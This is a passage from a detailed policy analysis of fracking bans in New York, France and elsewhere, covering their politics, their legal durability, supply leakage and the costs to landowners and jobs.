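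With 16 countries, "sufficient" describes a pattern and doesn't establish that concern caused the restrictions. Concern may have led governments to restrict fracking, or a government's own warnings may have increased concern. The result also may not apply to places with a large existing industry, because no European country had a large shale gas industry. In New York, the main statewide polls never found a majority for a ban before Cuomo announced one.

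### Parties

Fracking was not a partisan issue in New York at first. Both houses of the legislature passed the 2008 permit law with overwhelming support from both parties. The national Sierra Club, one of the country's largest environmental groups, backed natural gas as a replacement for coal and did not come out against fracking until 2012.

In Dokshin's data, towns with more Democratic voters were no more likely than others to pass an ordinance in March 2010. By July 2013, a town whose Democratic vote was about 12 percentage points higher was more than twice as likely to pass one. Support for the small Green Party mattered at the start, but its effect faded within a year. In the town of Covert, supporters of drilling mailed residents a postcard that read "Liberals are coming to Covert!"

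As the issue became partisan, ordinances spread to municipalities that had been unlikely to pass them because they were far from the proposed wells. The four ordinances closest to the wells and the seven farthest away all came from municipalities with Democratic majorities. Nine of the municipalities that passed ordinances weren't above either of the two shales companies were interested in.

Party politics therefore helps explain which American towns passed bans, but it doesn't reliably predict which national and state governments did. A conservative majority passed the French ban. A center-right government was in power when Bulgaria's parliament voted for a ban in January 2012, and a Republican governor signed Maryland's. Democrats won full control of Colorado's government in 2018 but settled for stricter rules instead of a ban. Van de Graaf and colleagues likewise found that the parties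 in government mattered only in combination with other conditions.

### Who had the final say

American campaigners won most often in local government, where their victories were least secure. Yue and Wen, in *Elite Conflict and Industry Regulation*, count more than 500 local bans between 2011 and 2020. Bans were more common in states with a wide political gap between liberal cities and conservative rural areas. The industry responded by hiring more lobbyists in state capitals, especially where state politicians shared its outlook. States with more of this lobbying were more likely to pass laws overriding local rules. This is a correlation, since a legislature that already favors drilling is both more attractive to lobbyists and more likely to override cities. But it is consistent with what happened in Texas, where the legislature overrode local bans after Denton voted for one.

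French opponents of fracking had to persuade only the national government, which had granted the licenses and could also forbid the drilling. In New York, a state agency could withhold permits without a vote. Scotland imposed an indefinite moratorium in 2017 even though the British government was firmly committed to fracking (Timonina, 2022).

Central control doesn't favor either side, though. IPI's *Blame Government and the Greens for Europe's Energy Crisis*, an article from an American free-market think tank, quotes research that found national governments also made the decisions in Eastern Europe. Bulgaria used that power to ban fracking, and Poland to promote drilling. The level of government matters because it determines whose interests count. A town board near the Pennsylvania border heard from landowners its members knew, while the governor of New York also answered to millions of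 people who would never live near a well or receive a royalty.

### Did France ban shale gas because it had nuclear power?

Nuclear reactors supplied roughly three-quarters of France's electricity in 2011, so the country didn't need shale gas to generate power. This probably made the ban easier to accept. But many French homes and factories burned gas directly, and France imported nearly all of it, so there was still a case for producing gas domestically.

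There is little evidence from other countries that governments banned fracking because they had enough energy. Van de Graaf and colleagues found that energy security had no impact on how the 16 countries they studied regulated shale gas. Bulgaria banned fracking even though it depended heavily on Russian gas. Poland also worried about Russian supplies, but its government backed the industry.

*The Power of Policy Regimes* (Goldthau and LaBelle, 2016) used a large set of interviews to compare those two countries and looked for the cause in the strength of the political arrangements behind each policy. Goldthau's later book, *The Politics of Shale Gas in Eastern Europe*, points to three factors: procedures, the inclusion of affected groups, and whether the government had a convincing story about why the country needed shale gas. This is a plausible account of two cases, but a policy that survives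 will usually look as though it had strong support, and interviews after the event can't fully correct for that.

### Did bans pass only where little was at stake?

A skeptic could conclude that campaigners won where a ban meant giving up almost no drilling. Vermont had no gas, Maryland had only a small part of the Marcellus Shale, and many New York towns banned wells that nobody had proposed to drill. Where a ban would have closed a large industry, as in Pennsylvania or Texas, the state never passed one.

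New York and France are the hardest cases for the skeptic to explain, because both governments turned down benefits that looked substantial at the time. Companies had filed 92 applications for large-scale fracking wells in New York, and state officials expected thousands more. Cecot cites a study by Boslett and colleagues that used property values to estimate that residents of New York's shale-rich towns placed a positive net value on fracking. France was thought to have more shale gas than any other European country except Poland.

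The skeptic can reply that those deposits were never as rich as early estimates suggested. In August 2011 the US Geological Survey estimated that companies could recover about 84 trillion cubic feet of gas from the Marcellus. The US Energy Information Administration had been using a figure of about 410 trillion, which it cut to 141 trillion the following year. The agency also lowered its estimate of France's recoverable shale gas from 180 trillion cubic feet in 2011 to 137 trillion in 2013. Estimates for French shale oil were just as uncertain. Chailleux and Moyson report that Hess Oil put the recoverable oil in the Paris basin at between 1 billion and 6.4 billion barrels.

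The lower Marcellus estimates don't prove much about New York, because they covered the whole formation, and companies in Pennsylvania went on to produce enormous amounts of gas from it. Geography is a better argument. Dokshin notes that the Marcellus is deep enough for gas production only in the part of New York near the Pennsylvania border, and that all the applications came from seven counties. New York gave up a real industry, but it would have operated only in a small part of the state.

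The reply is stronger for France, because of what happened in Poland. The American agency had estimated Poland's recoverable shale gas at 187 trillion cubic feet in 2011. The Polish Geological Institute's most likely range, published a year later, was 12 to 27 trillion. Companies drilled about 70 exploratory wells without starting commercial production, and by the end of 2015 the big international oil companies had given up. French shale is different rock and might have done better, but Poland shows how unreliable the early estimates were.

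French deputies passed the ban in 2011, when the American estimate was at its highest and Polish drilling had barely begun. If the gas was never there, France gave up little by banning fracking, but the deputies could not have known that, so it does not explain their vote.

The argument that bans won where little was at stake is stronger when the stakes are measured by how many people depended on the industry than by the size of the shale deposits. Neither New York nor France had a shale industry with workers, suppliers and royalty recipients who would defend it. New York's landowners had signed leases and hoped for income, but most had not begun to depend on it. In Pennsylvania, companies were already drilling on a large scale while New York was still revising its study.

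## How well have the bans lasted?

Most of the state and national bans in this history are still in force, including those in France, New York, Maryland and Vermont. Nova Scotia repealed its ban in 2025, and England lifted its moratorium for about five weeks in 2022. A California judge tentatively ruled in October 2026 that the state's ban is invalid, and New Brunswick has been reviewing its ban since August.

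How hard it is to undo a ban depends partly on who made it.

| Kind of rule | Who can undo it | Example | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive pause | A minister or cabinet | England, 2019 | Lifted and restored in 2022 |
| Agency regulation | The agency, or a judge who finds its reasons inadequate | California, 2024 | Tentatively ruled invalid in October |
| Statute | A majority of legislators, or a court on constitutional grounds | New York, 2020 | In force, under challenge |
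| Statute | The same | Nova Scotia, 2014 | Repealed in 2025 |
| Constitutional rule | Usually voters or a large majority of legislators | Florida, 2018 (offshore drilling only) | In force |

### Pauses that a cabinet can end

The British government halted fracking for shale gas in England in November 2019, after a well near Blackpool set off earthquakes. Ministers simply announced that they would stop granting a consent companies needed, so a later minister could reverse the policy without asking Parliament. Liz Truss became prime minister in September 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made gas extremely expensive, and her government lifted the moratorium that month. Many of her own MPs objected. She resigned on 20 October, the day after a chaotic vote on fracking in the House of Commons. Rishi Sunak, her successor from the same party, restored the moratorium within days of taking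 office, before any company had time to frack a well.

The Labour government has promised to ban fracking in law, but plans to do so indirectly. Drill or Drop's *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (2026) reports that Martin McCluskey, an energy minister, told MPs in September 2026 that a new bill would end the issuing of exploration and production licenses, including any that companies could use for fracking. This would not cancel existing licenses. The moratorium would apparently remain the main obstacle for companies that hold them, and a future government could lift it as easily as Truss did.

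New Brunswick, in eastern Canada, has reconsidered its moratorium several times. Brian Gallant's Liberal government imposed it in 2014, after defeating a Conservative government that wanted shale gas to bring jobs to the indebted province. A commission then studied the issue for a year. In its report, it acknowledged that low gas prices made shale development unlikely in the short term, as BOE Report (2016), an oil industry news site, noted. Three months later, a minister announced that the moratorium would stay, according to The Canadian Press' *Ban on fracking in New Brunswick will continue indefinitely* (2016).

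New Brunswick's Conservatives returned to power in 2018 and soon sought support for lifting part of the province's fracking moratorium (Global News, *New Brunswick legislators set to vote on partial lifting of fracking moratorium*). The next year, the cabinet exempted an area around the town of Sussex, but no shale boom followed.

On 26 August 2026 New Brunswick's Liberal premier, Susan Holt, announced a review of the province's whole fracking moratorium. She had backed the moratorium as recently as 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *N.B. to review ban on fracking amid U.S. tariffs, premier says* (2026). The radio station CJME reported her saying that the province had to secure its autonomy during the trade war with the United States. She did not promise to allow more drilling. Environmental groups and at least one First Nation objected at once, and the government expects to decide in January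 2027, according to NB Media Co-op's *New Brunswick to review fracking moratorium, prompting pushback from environmentalists* (2026).

### Why a judge may cancel California's ban

California officials began refusing fracking permits in 2021 and turned the refusals into a regulation in 2024. An agency usually can't repeal a regulation as quickly as a minister can end a pause, because it has to publish a proposal and answer comments. But a judge can strike down a regulation because the agency did not explain it well enough, a risk that statutes mostly don't face.

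The Western States Petroleum Association, Chevron and Aera Energy sued the state in 2021 and 2022 in Kern County, the center of California's oil industry. On 8 October 2026 the court issued a tentative ruling in their favor that would invalidate the state's fracking ban. The best account is *Tentative Court Decision Invalidates California's Landmark Fracking Ban* (2026), from the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group that supports the ban.

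The judge rejected some of the industry's claims but found that officials had not shown a "rational, evidence-based connection" between the harms they had identified from fracking and a ban on every fracking job in the state, when they could have regulated the practice or turned down particular jobs. If the ruling becomes final, it will cancel the regulation and make officials reconsider permits they denied more than five years ago. The state could appeal, and could presumably also readopt the ban with a fuller explanation.

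According to the Center, a final decision usually follows within 50 days of a tentative one, in this case by 27 November. It is unclear whether the judge has issued it. The immediate effect on oil production would be small, because the state estimates that the ban affects 0.4% of it. Several counties, including Monterey, also have their own fracking bans.

New York officials concluded in 2015 that no safeguards could sufficiently reduce the harms of fracking, according to Earthjustice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Intervene* (2026). That conclusion at least addressed why the state chose a ban over strict rules, so the long study also gave the state a better record to defend.

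### What New York gained from a statute

Until 2020, New York's ban was only an agency decision, and a governor who wanted fracking could have told the state's environmental agency, DEC, to reopen its study. In 2020 the legislature wrote the ban into state law, so lifting it now takes a vote of both houses. Catskill Mountainkeeper, a group that had campaigned for the ban, reported seeing no industry opposition to the law. The group isn't neutral, but its report is plausible because companies had by then gone twelve years without a permit for large-scale fracking in New York and had little at stake there.

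The statute became more important in 2026. In March, Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, said she had rejected pressure from President Trump to allow fracking (French 2026, *Hochul says she rebuffed Trump on fracking*). Earthjustice, unimpressed, pointed out in *Governor Hochul Becomes Nation’s Only Governor to Weaken State’s Climate Law* that the ban was already law. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, promised to allow fracking to make energy more affordable, according to Newsday. Hochul defeated him easily on 3 November (Campbell, Wuthmann and Kim 2026, *Kathy Hochul re-elected New York governor, defeats Bruce Blakeman*). If Blakeman had won, he would still have had to persuade the legislature to change the law.

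However, a statute lasts only as long as a majority wants to keep it. Nova Scotia's legislature banned high-volume fracking in 2014. In early 2025 Premier Tim Houston's Progressive Conservatives, who had just won a large majority, repealed the ban in one session, along with a ban on uranium mining. Houston argued that the province had to develop its own resources because of American tariff threats. England's moratorium, which looked much weaker on paper, is still in force.

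A constitutional ban should be harder to repeal, but there are few examples to judge by. The closest is in Florida, where voters banned oil and gas drilling in the state's coastal waters in 2018, though the ban does not cover fracking on land. Repealing it would take another statewide vote, with at least 60% in favor. The level of government also matters. Longmont's ban was in its city charter, the nearest thing a city has to a constitution, but that did not protect it from state law.

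### The French ban in court

France's ban is an ordinary statute. Schuepbach Energy, a small company that lost two shale gas licenses in 2011, challenged it, and the country's highest administrative court referred the constitutional questions to the Constitutional Council, which can strike down laws. The Council upheld the ban, answering Schuepbach's arguments one by one in *Decision no. 2013-346 QPC of 11 October 2013* (2013).

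Schuepbach first complained of unequal treatment, because France still let geothermal companies fracture rock to extract heat. The Council replied that geothermal fracturing differs in the number of wells, the type of rock and the substances companies add to the water. Parliament had concluded that geothermal fracturing did not carry the same environmental risks, and the Council held that Parliament could treat the two kinds of fracturing differently.

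The company also argued that the ban violated its freedom of enterprise. The Council agreed that the ban was "general and absolute" and that it restricted conventional drilling as well as shale. But it held that parliament may limit business freedom in the general interest if the harm is not disproportionate to the goal, and that this ban was not disproportionate given current knowledge and techniques. That wording could help a future challenger who argues that the science or the technology has changed.

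More money was at stake in Schuepbach's claim to its licenses. The company said the state had taken its property and its legally acquired rights. The Council held that a license to search a defined area for a limited time is not property. It also found that parliament had not interfered with acquired rights, because cancelling the license of a company that planned to frack merely followed from the new ban on fracking.

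Finally, Schuepbach argued that the ban violated the precautionary principle. The Environment Charter says that precautionary measures should be temporary and proportionate, and the ban had no end date. The Council dismissed this argument as irrelevant, with hardly any explanation. It also refused to consider the Charter's call to balance environmental protection with economic development, because that article creates no right that a company can invoke in this kind of case.

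The environment minister, Philippe Martin, celebrated a "legal, ecological and political victory," according to AFP's *France upholds fracking ban* (2013). The decision was a broad win for the government, but the Council had ruled only on whether the law was constitutional, and the government could still misapply it.

In January 2016 an administrative court at Cergy-Pontoise, near Paris, annulled the government's cancellation of Total's Montélimar license. Total had sent the required report and declared no use of fracking, so neither of the law's grounds for cancellation applied. The environment minister, Ségolène Royal, said the state would appeal. The judgment exposed a weakness in how the government had enforced the law, but it did not reopen France to shale gas, because Total was still not allowed to frack.

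### How France closed the remaining gaps

The Socialists, who had voted against the 2011 law because they thought it too weak, came to power in 2012 and enforced it strictly. In September 2012 they rejected eight license applications for projects that would have needed fracking. President François Hollande then promised that nobody would explore for shale gas during his term, as ministers reminded the Assemblée nationale in a written answer.

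Some members of his government still hoped to extract the gas by another method. In 2012 Arnaud Montebourg, the industry minister, commissioned a report on alternatives. The experts who wrote it recommended testing a nonflammable form of propane, already used in asthma inhalers and fire extinguishers, in place of water. According to Jones Day's *Shale Gas In France* (2015), they estimated that shale gas could at best bring France €100 billion and up to 225,000 jobs. The government set the report aside, saying that the method lacked testing and that the propane was itself a greenhouse gas. In April 2015 Royal said that shale gas was no longer a viable topic.

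In December 2017, under President Emmanuel Macron, parliament passed a much broader law. It ended new licenses to explore for oil and gas of any kind, with narrow exceptions, and will generally end production by 2040. It also widened the fracking ban to cover any method that raises the pressure in the rock's pores above the weight of the rock overhead, so companies could not get around the ban by using propane instead of water.

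The 2017 law resolved the left's old objection to the ban's wording and made the ban harder to undo. A government that wanted shale gas would now have to restore licensing as well as repeal the fracking ban, and this would reopen an argument about climate policy as a whole.

### Does New York's ban take landowners' property?

The main legal threat to New York's ban comes from private owners of minerals, who hold a kind of property right that Schuepbach lacked. Madison Woodward and his son Thomas bought 164 acres in Delaware County, near the Pennsylvania border, in 2011. In 2019 they sold the surface and kept the minerals. On 16 April 2026 they sued three state officials in federal court. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that campaigns for property rights, is representing them for free.

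The Woodwards' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says that New York's ban on high-volume fracking has taken their property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. It argues that the ban makes their property worthless because all they own is gas in shale, and high-volume fracking is the only commercially viable way to extract it.

This argument draws on the well-established rule in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), where the US Supreme Court held that a regulation normally counts as a taking if it leaves land with no economically beneficial use. The Woodwards can reasonably claim that gas thousands of feet underground has no other use. They also point to wells in Pennsylvania, about 25 miles away, as evidence that theirs could be productive.

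It is hard to decide what counts as "the property." Courts usually look at everything the owner has, and the Woodwards once owned a surface with some value. They separated the minerals from it themselves, four years after the state announced in its formal findings that it would approve no large-scale fracking. If owners could create a total loss that way, anyone could turn a partial restriction into a taking by selling the unrestricted part. In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), the Supreme Court told judges to consider, among other things, whether an owner should have expected the regulation to apply to the land as a whole.

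The Woodwards' expectations in 2011 are also open to question, since New York had issued no permits for this kind of well since 2008. They reply, correctly, that officials at the time described the pause as temporary. Buying land after a restriction begins does not automatically defeat a takings claim, but a buyer in 2011 was plainly taking a risk.

The Woodwards may have even more trouble with the remedy they want. They are asking the court to stop New York from enforcing its fracking restrictions anywhere in the state. They don't seek money, partly because federal courts generally can't order a state to pay damages. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected another landowner's takings claim over the fracking ban because the state was immune. The Woodwards sued officials instead, which lets them seek an order against future enforcement. But the Supreme Court held in *Knick v. Township of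 Scott* (2019) that courts should not normally block a regulation as a taking if the owner has some way to obtain compensation, such as a suit in state court.

In June 2026, three environmental groups that had helped win the ban, represented by Earthjustice, asked to join the case on the state's side, and the state agreed. The groups wanted the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that it came too late and that a statewide order was the wrong remedy. The parties had not yet exchanged evidence.

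If a court ruled that New York's ban was a taking, the ban's survival would depend on the remedy. If the court awarded only compensation, the state could pay and keep the ban, but it would then face similar claims from other mineral owners, and legislators might find the ban too expensive. An order against enforcement would end the ban directly.

### Are bans attacked when energy is expensive?

Several of these cases suggest that bans are more vulnerable when energy is expensive or the economy is under threat. Truss lifted England's moratorium during an energy crisis. Houston and Holt both cited an economic threat from the United States, and Blakeman campaigned on affordability. In 2013, AFP reported that French ministers faced growing pressure to repeal their ban because of energy prices and unemployment. New Brunswick's government, by contrast, extended its moratorium in 2016, when cheap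 gas had left companies with little reason to drill.

This explanation also only partly fits New Brunswick. The province had economic problems throughout the period, so they can't explain why its policy changed when it did. Gas was still fairly cheap when the Conservatives partly lifted the moratorium. A change of governing party explains the 2014 and 2018 decisions better than prices do. The 2026 review is harder to explain that way, because the party that imposed the moratorium is now reconsidering it. The trade war is a more likely cause.

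The lawsuits don't fit the pattern well. Oil companies in California sued soon after officials began denying permits, as companies usually do whatever the price of oil. The Woodwards sued after New York extended its restrictions to other ways of fracturing rock. High prices could have given both groups more reason to sue by making the blocked oil and gas more valuable, but both had enough reason without them.

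High energy prices are much more likely to prompt an attack on a ban than to make it succeed. Gas was still expensive in Britain when Sunak restored the moratorium. Bulgaria did not lift its ban after Russia cut off the country's gas supplies in April 2022. The clearest comparison is within New York. In 2026 Hochul and the legislature scaled back the state's climate targets over energy costs, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Green Advocates Reckon With Climate Loss to Hochul* (2026), but left the fracking ban alone.

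One possible reason is that a climate law can raise bills in ways voters notice, while lifting a fracking ban would produce no gas for years. Another is that a ban leaves fewer people to oppose it, because companies leave and nobody starts earning a living from the banned activity. Both explanations are guesses. These cases are also the ones that made the news, so a proper test would have to include the bans that nobody attacked when energy was expensive.

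### Getting around a definition

A ban on a technique gives companies a reason to change the technique, and this has happened twice in New York. The state's rules apply to wells that use at least 300,000 gallons of water as the main fracturing fluid. They cover ordinary shale wells, which DEC had estimated would each take 2.4 million to 7.8 million gallons, but not wells fractured without water. In July 2015, days after the state made its ban official, a group of landowners and a company in Tioga County applied to fracture a well with gelled propane.

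The 2020 statute stopped permits for fracking with propane until DEC had studied the effects. It set no deadline, and the Woodwards say DEC has not started. Legislators had written into law the kind of open-ended study that had earlier helped campaigners by accident. In 2023 a company called Southern Tier Solutions wrote to thousands of landowners, offering to lease their gas and extract it with carbon dioxide. In 2024 the legislature added the words "or carbon dioxide" to the ban.

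None of these alternatives produced any shale gas in New York. The Woodwards themselves say that neither propane nor carbon dioxide has yet proved commercially practicable in the state's shale. The loophole therefore looks less serious than campaigners feared. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Federal lawsuit challenges New York’s ban on energy abundance* claims that New York destroyed the property's value by banning every alternative. The Woodwards' statement weakens that claim too, because if the alternatives don't work, banning them took away the hope of future income more than actual income.

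England's fracking moratorium applies only to operations that inject more than 1,000 cubic meters of fluid in a single stage, or more than 10,000 in total. Companies are now trying to use this gap to do smaller jobs at three sites, Burniston and West Newton in Yorkshire and Wressle in Lincolnshire. They would use a proppant squeeze, which also cracks rock with high-pressure fluid to make oil or gas flow faster.

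In September, McCluskey refused to ban it. He told MPs that these jobs are usually short, affect only rock close to the well, and take place in conventional oil and gas fields. He also said there was no clear evidence that they cause earthquakes people can feel. Claire Young, a Liberal Democrat MP, replied that the technique and purpose are the same as in fracking, and that the law should define fracking by its purpose and effects instead of an "arbitrary measure of fluid." Alison Hume, the Labour MP whose constituency includes Burniston, said there was strong evidence that small operations carry the same risks.

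McCluskey has a point about scale, because a small job in sandstone does not open up a shale gas field. But the limits are high for a rule meant to separate small jobs from large ones. Ten thousand cubic meters is about 2.6 million US gallons, nearly nine times New York's limit and within the range that DEC expected for a complete shale well. Hume's argument about daily life is stronger than her argument about earthquakes, because people in Burniston would get the drilling rig, the lights and the trucks whether the well was above or below the limit.

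The obvious remedy is a broader definition, which France adopted in 2017. California's regulation was broad from the start. The draft covered fracking and other well-stimulation techniques, the radio station KVPR (2024) reported. In the United States, though, closing every gap can create a legal problem. The more methods New York forbids, the easier it is for a mineral owner to argue that no use of the property remains. California's judge objected because the state had banned the practice everywhere without explaining why a narrower rule would not be enough.

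## Did the bans shrink the gas industry or only move it?

American gas output has more than doubled since 2007, the year before New York stopped issuing permits for large-scale fracking. The bans kept shale drilling out of the places that passed them, but their effect is hard to find in the national figures. The table shows annual output in billion cubic feet.

| | 2007 | 2011 | 2014 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
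| US shale gas | 1,293 | 7,994 | 13,447 | 32,868 (2024) |
| All US gas | 19,266 | 22,902 | 25,890 | 39,288 (2025) |
| Pennsylvania | 182 | 1,311 | 4,258 | 7,676 (2025) |
| New York | 55 | 31 | 20 | 9 (2024) |

All these figures come from the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA). The shale row combines *U.S. Shale Production* (2022) with *Natural gas, wet after lease separation, proved reserves and production*. The national totals are from *U.S. Dry Natural Gas Production* (2026), and the state figures are from *Pennsylvania Natural Gas Marketed Production* (2026) and *New York Dry Natural Gas Production* (2026). Dry gas is what remains after processors remove liquids such as propane. The shale row counts gas before that step, so dividing it by the national total would overstate shale's share. In 2024, shale and similarly dense rock supplied 79% of the country's dry gas, according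 to Oil & Gas Journal (2024).

New York's gas output fell by more than 80%, but the ban probably had little to do with that. The state's older, smaller wells, which the ban never covered, were running down, and low prices gave companies little reason to replace them. The price American producers received for gas fell by 56.8% between 2007 and 2012 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2013).

New York had no shale industry to move, and companies were already heading for Pennsylvania when New York stopped issuing permits, so the table is not evidence that drilling moved from one state to the other. Boslett, Guilfoos and Lang (2015) argue in *Valuation of Expectations* that drilling in Pennsylvania and elsewhere was growing so fast from 2008 to 2011 that New York's absence made no difference to it. Their study depends on this claim and did not measure it directly, but the claim fits the timing.

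### Where New York and France get their gas

New York banned fracking but kept using gas. The state used 1,325 billion cubic feet in 2024, according to EIA's *Summary statistics for natural gas*, 12% more than the 2007 figure in EIA's *New York Natural Gas Total Consumption* (2024). Its own wells produced enough gas in 2024 to supply the state for about two and a half days.

Much of the rest comes from Pennsylvania. Net flows from there into New York rose from 110 billion cubic feet in 2007 to 721 billion in 2014 and 1,035 billion in 2023, according to EIA's *New York Natural Gas Net Receipts From Pennsylvania* (2025). Some of that gas continues to other states and to Canada. About 98% of Pennsylvania's output now comes from shale wells, judging by EIA's *Pennsylvania Natural Gas Gross Withdrawals from Shale Gas* (2025), so New Yorkers who heat their homes with gas are very likely using fracked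 gas.

Local wells might have made that gas cheaper, but the savings for households would have been limited. In 2024, New York utilities paid an average of $4.16 per thousand cubic feet for gas delivered to their networks, and households paid $16.58. Three-quarters of the household price was for other things, such as local pipes and the utility's costs, which drilling in New York would hardly have changed.

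France imports gas by pipeline and as liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid for shipping. The United States became a large LNG exporter only after France and New York had passed their bans. Its exports rose from 0.5 billion cubic feet a day in 2016 to 15.0 billion in 2025, making it the world's largest exporter, according to EIA's *Ten years after first Sabine Pass cargo* (2026). EIA's *U.S. LNG exports rose 23% in the first half of 2026* (2026) reports an average of 17.4 billion a day for that period.

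The United States has shipped LNG to France since 2018. The monthly figures in EIA's *Liquefied U.S. Natural Gas Exports to France* (2026) add up to 171 billion cubic feet in 2021 and 571 billion in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and Europe needed other suppliers. The 2025 total was 533 billion. France uses a little over a trillion cubic feet a year, so American gas could cover nearly half of its needs, although some of the gas landed in French ports goes on to neighboring countries. Norway is another major supplier.

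Nobody can trace a tanker's gas to particular American wells, but if the cargoes match the U.S. mix, about four-fifths of the American gas shipped to France came from shale and similar rock. The French ban does not cover imported gas. It did not necessarily cause these imports, because France would have needed them anyway if its shale had proved as unproductive as Poland's.

### How much of the banned gas comes back

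Leakage is the share of production stopped in one place that is replaced by extra production elsewhere. It can occur in any industry that can move, including AI computing. For gas, its size depends on how producers and buyers respond to price.

Suppose a ban takes 1.2% of the gas off a market. The price rises until other producers pump enough extra gas, and buyers cut their use enough, to close the gap. The elasticity of supply, *s*, is the percentage by which other producers raise output when the price goes up by 1%. The elasticity of demand, *d*, is the percentage by which buyers cut their use in response to the same increase.

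Let *s* be 0.8 and *d* be 0.4. A price rise of 1% then brings in 0.8% more gas from elsewhere and cuts consumption by 0.4%, which together cover the missing 1.2%. Two-thirds of the banned gas has come back, and one-third is a real reduction. In general:

leakage = *s* / (*s* + *d*)

These two values are illustrative, and the result depends only on their ratio. If producers and buyers are equally responsive to price, production elsewhere replaces half the lost gas, whether both values are 0.1 or 1.

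Published estimates for American gas are similar. In 2015 the economists Catherine Hausman and Ryan Kellogg estimated a long-run supply elasticity of about 0.8 and long-run demand elasticities from about 0.2 for households to nearly 0.6 for industry. With those numbers, producers elsewhere would replace between 57% and 80% of the withdrawn gas.

Producers respond much less to price in the short run. In 2025 the benchmark American gas price rose by 60%, while output grew by 5.3 billion cubic feet a day, or just under 5%, according to EIA's *U.S. natural gas production reached a new record in 2025* (2026). That implies an elasticity of less than 0.1, though this is only a rough guide because a new pipeline also affected output. A government that shut down working wells could therefore cause a shortage for a year or two. New York and France instead blocked wells that had not yet been drilled,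 which gave producers elsewhere years to adjust, so the long-run figures are the better ones to use.

*Energizing New York* (2016), from the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby, cites an estimate that the state's part of the Marcellus could hold more than 9 trillion cubic feet of gas. Extracting 9 trillion over 30 years would yield 300 billion cubic feet a year, or 0.8% of current American output. If producers elsewhere replaced two-thirds of that, New York's ban would reduce national output by 100 billion cubic feet a year, which is less than the country produced on an average day in 2025.

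The estimate of 9 trillion cubic feet may be too low, since Pennsylvania now produces that much in about 14 months. But even if New York had built an industry a tenth the size of Pennsylvania's without the ban, the net reduction would be only about two days of American gas output a year.

The formula leaves out several things that matter for gas:

- **Pipelines.** It treats the country as one market. If the pipes into a region are full, gas from elsewhere can't replace what a ban removes, and local prices rise instead.
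- **Oil.** The Permian basin of Texas and New Mexico supplies 23% of American gas, and much of that comes up as a by-product of oil drilling. Its output depends heavily on the price of oil.
- **Exports.** American gas now competes with gas from other exporters, so producers abroad can also fill a gap and buyers abroad can also cut back.
- **Other fuels.** Buyers who use less gas may insulate their homes, or they may burn coal.

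Methane is another omission, and including it could reverse the result for the climate. Wells leak about 0.6% of their gas in the Appalachian Basin, but about 3% in the regions that Sherwin and colleagues surveyed. If Appalachian wells in Pennsylvania replace two-thirds of New York's gas, methane emissions fall by a third. If wells that leak 3% replace the same amount, methane emissions more than triple, even though total gas production has fallen. The location of the replacement wells therefore matters as much as their number, though the comparison is approximate because the two leak rates come from different surveys.

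### What the ban cost landowners

In May 2008 a group of landowners in Broome County, New York, agreed to lease more than 50,000 acres to XTO Energy. Two months later the state stopped the drilling. Boslett and colleagues collected evidence on what such owners stood to gain. Signing bonuses averaged about $2,700 an acre and ranged from $50 to almost $6,000. Pennsylvania law guaranteed owners a royalty of at least 12.5%, and landowners in Bradford County, just across the state line, had received about $160 million in royalties by late 2012. That year, 45 New York towns passed resolutions in favor of drilling.

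To estimate how the halt affected property values, Boslett and colleagues compared house sales on the New York and Pennsylvania sides of the border from 2006 to 2011. Companies had not begun large-scale fracking in New York when the halt came in July 2008, so it changed only what buyers expected. New York prices should have fallen relative to Pennsylvania's if buyers had been looking forward to royalties, and risen if they had mainly feared pollution.

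Across 4,976 sales in five border counties, New York homes with private water wells lost about 10% of their value relative to similar homes in Pennsylvania. The researchers preferred a narrower comparison, limited to 1,018 sales within five miles of the border and above shale of similar thickness. The relative loss in that group was 23%, or about $25,500 on an average house.

This is good evidence that drilling rights had value, but the 23% estimate is less reliable than it looks. The halt came as the American housing market was collapsing, which may have affected the two states differently. Prices had moved in parallel before July 2008, which supports the estimate, but that comparison covers only two and a half years. When the researchers added homes on public water to correct for differences between the states' housing markets, the estimate dropped to 18% and became less certain. Owners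 of larger lots, who could expect bigger royalties, did not lose detectably more than others. The researchers attribute this to uncertainty about who would get paid, but it could also mean that something besides lost royalties lowered prices.

The study also measures what buyers believed at the time, and they may have valued the royalties correctly but underestimated the health risks. To test this, the researchers looked at Pennsylvania homes near new wells. The prices of those homes did not change, which the researchers took as a sign that buyers had known what to expect.

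*The Housing Market Impacts of Shale Gas Development* (Muehlenbachs, Spiller and Timmins, 2014) also used data from both states and found large losses for homes near shale wells that relied on groundwater. Homes on piped water gained slightly. Boslett and colleagues attribute the difference between their findings and earlier ones to who owned the gas. Much of the earlier evidence came from western Pennsylvania, where previous owners had often sold the minerals separately, so many residents lived near wells but received no royalties. Around the New York border, most homeowners still had their mineral rights. If this explanation is right, a ban takes money from people who own their gas and protects the home values of people who don't.

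Farmers were among those with the most to lose. In *The Impact of Energy Production on Farmland Markets*, Ifft and Yu used the same 2008 halt to study farmland. Their estimates imply a potential loss of more than $1 billion in farmland value across the Southern Tier, the part of New York along the Pennsylvania border.

### Jobs

The evidence that New York lost jobs is weaker. *The Economic Impact of Shale Gas Development* (Cosgrove, LaFave and colleagues, 2017) compared New York and Pennsylvania counties and zip codes from 2001 to 2013. Drilling raised employment and wages in mining and construction, but manufacturing employment fell enough to offset those job gains. There was no statistically significant effect on total employment or wages.

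There may still have been a modest gain that the data were too noisy to show. Other research found a large one. Princeton SPIA's *Hydraulic Fracturing Negatively Impacts Infant Health* (2017), a university news release, cites increases of 10% in employment, 7% in average income and 6% in house prices in communities with fracking. Part of the income gain came from royalties rather than wages. The border study is better evidence of what New York gave up, because it compares neighboring places that differed mainly in their rules. New Yorkers could also take jobs on Pennsylvania rigs without moving, which would make the ban look less harmful to employment than it would have been in an isolated region.

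### Babies born near wells

In 2017, three years after New York's health review, Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Katherine Meckel published a much larger study of births, covering more than 1.1 million in Pennsylvania from 2004 to 2013.

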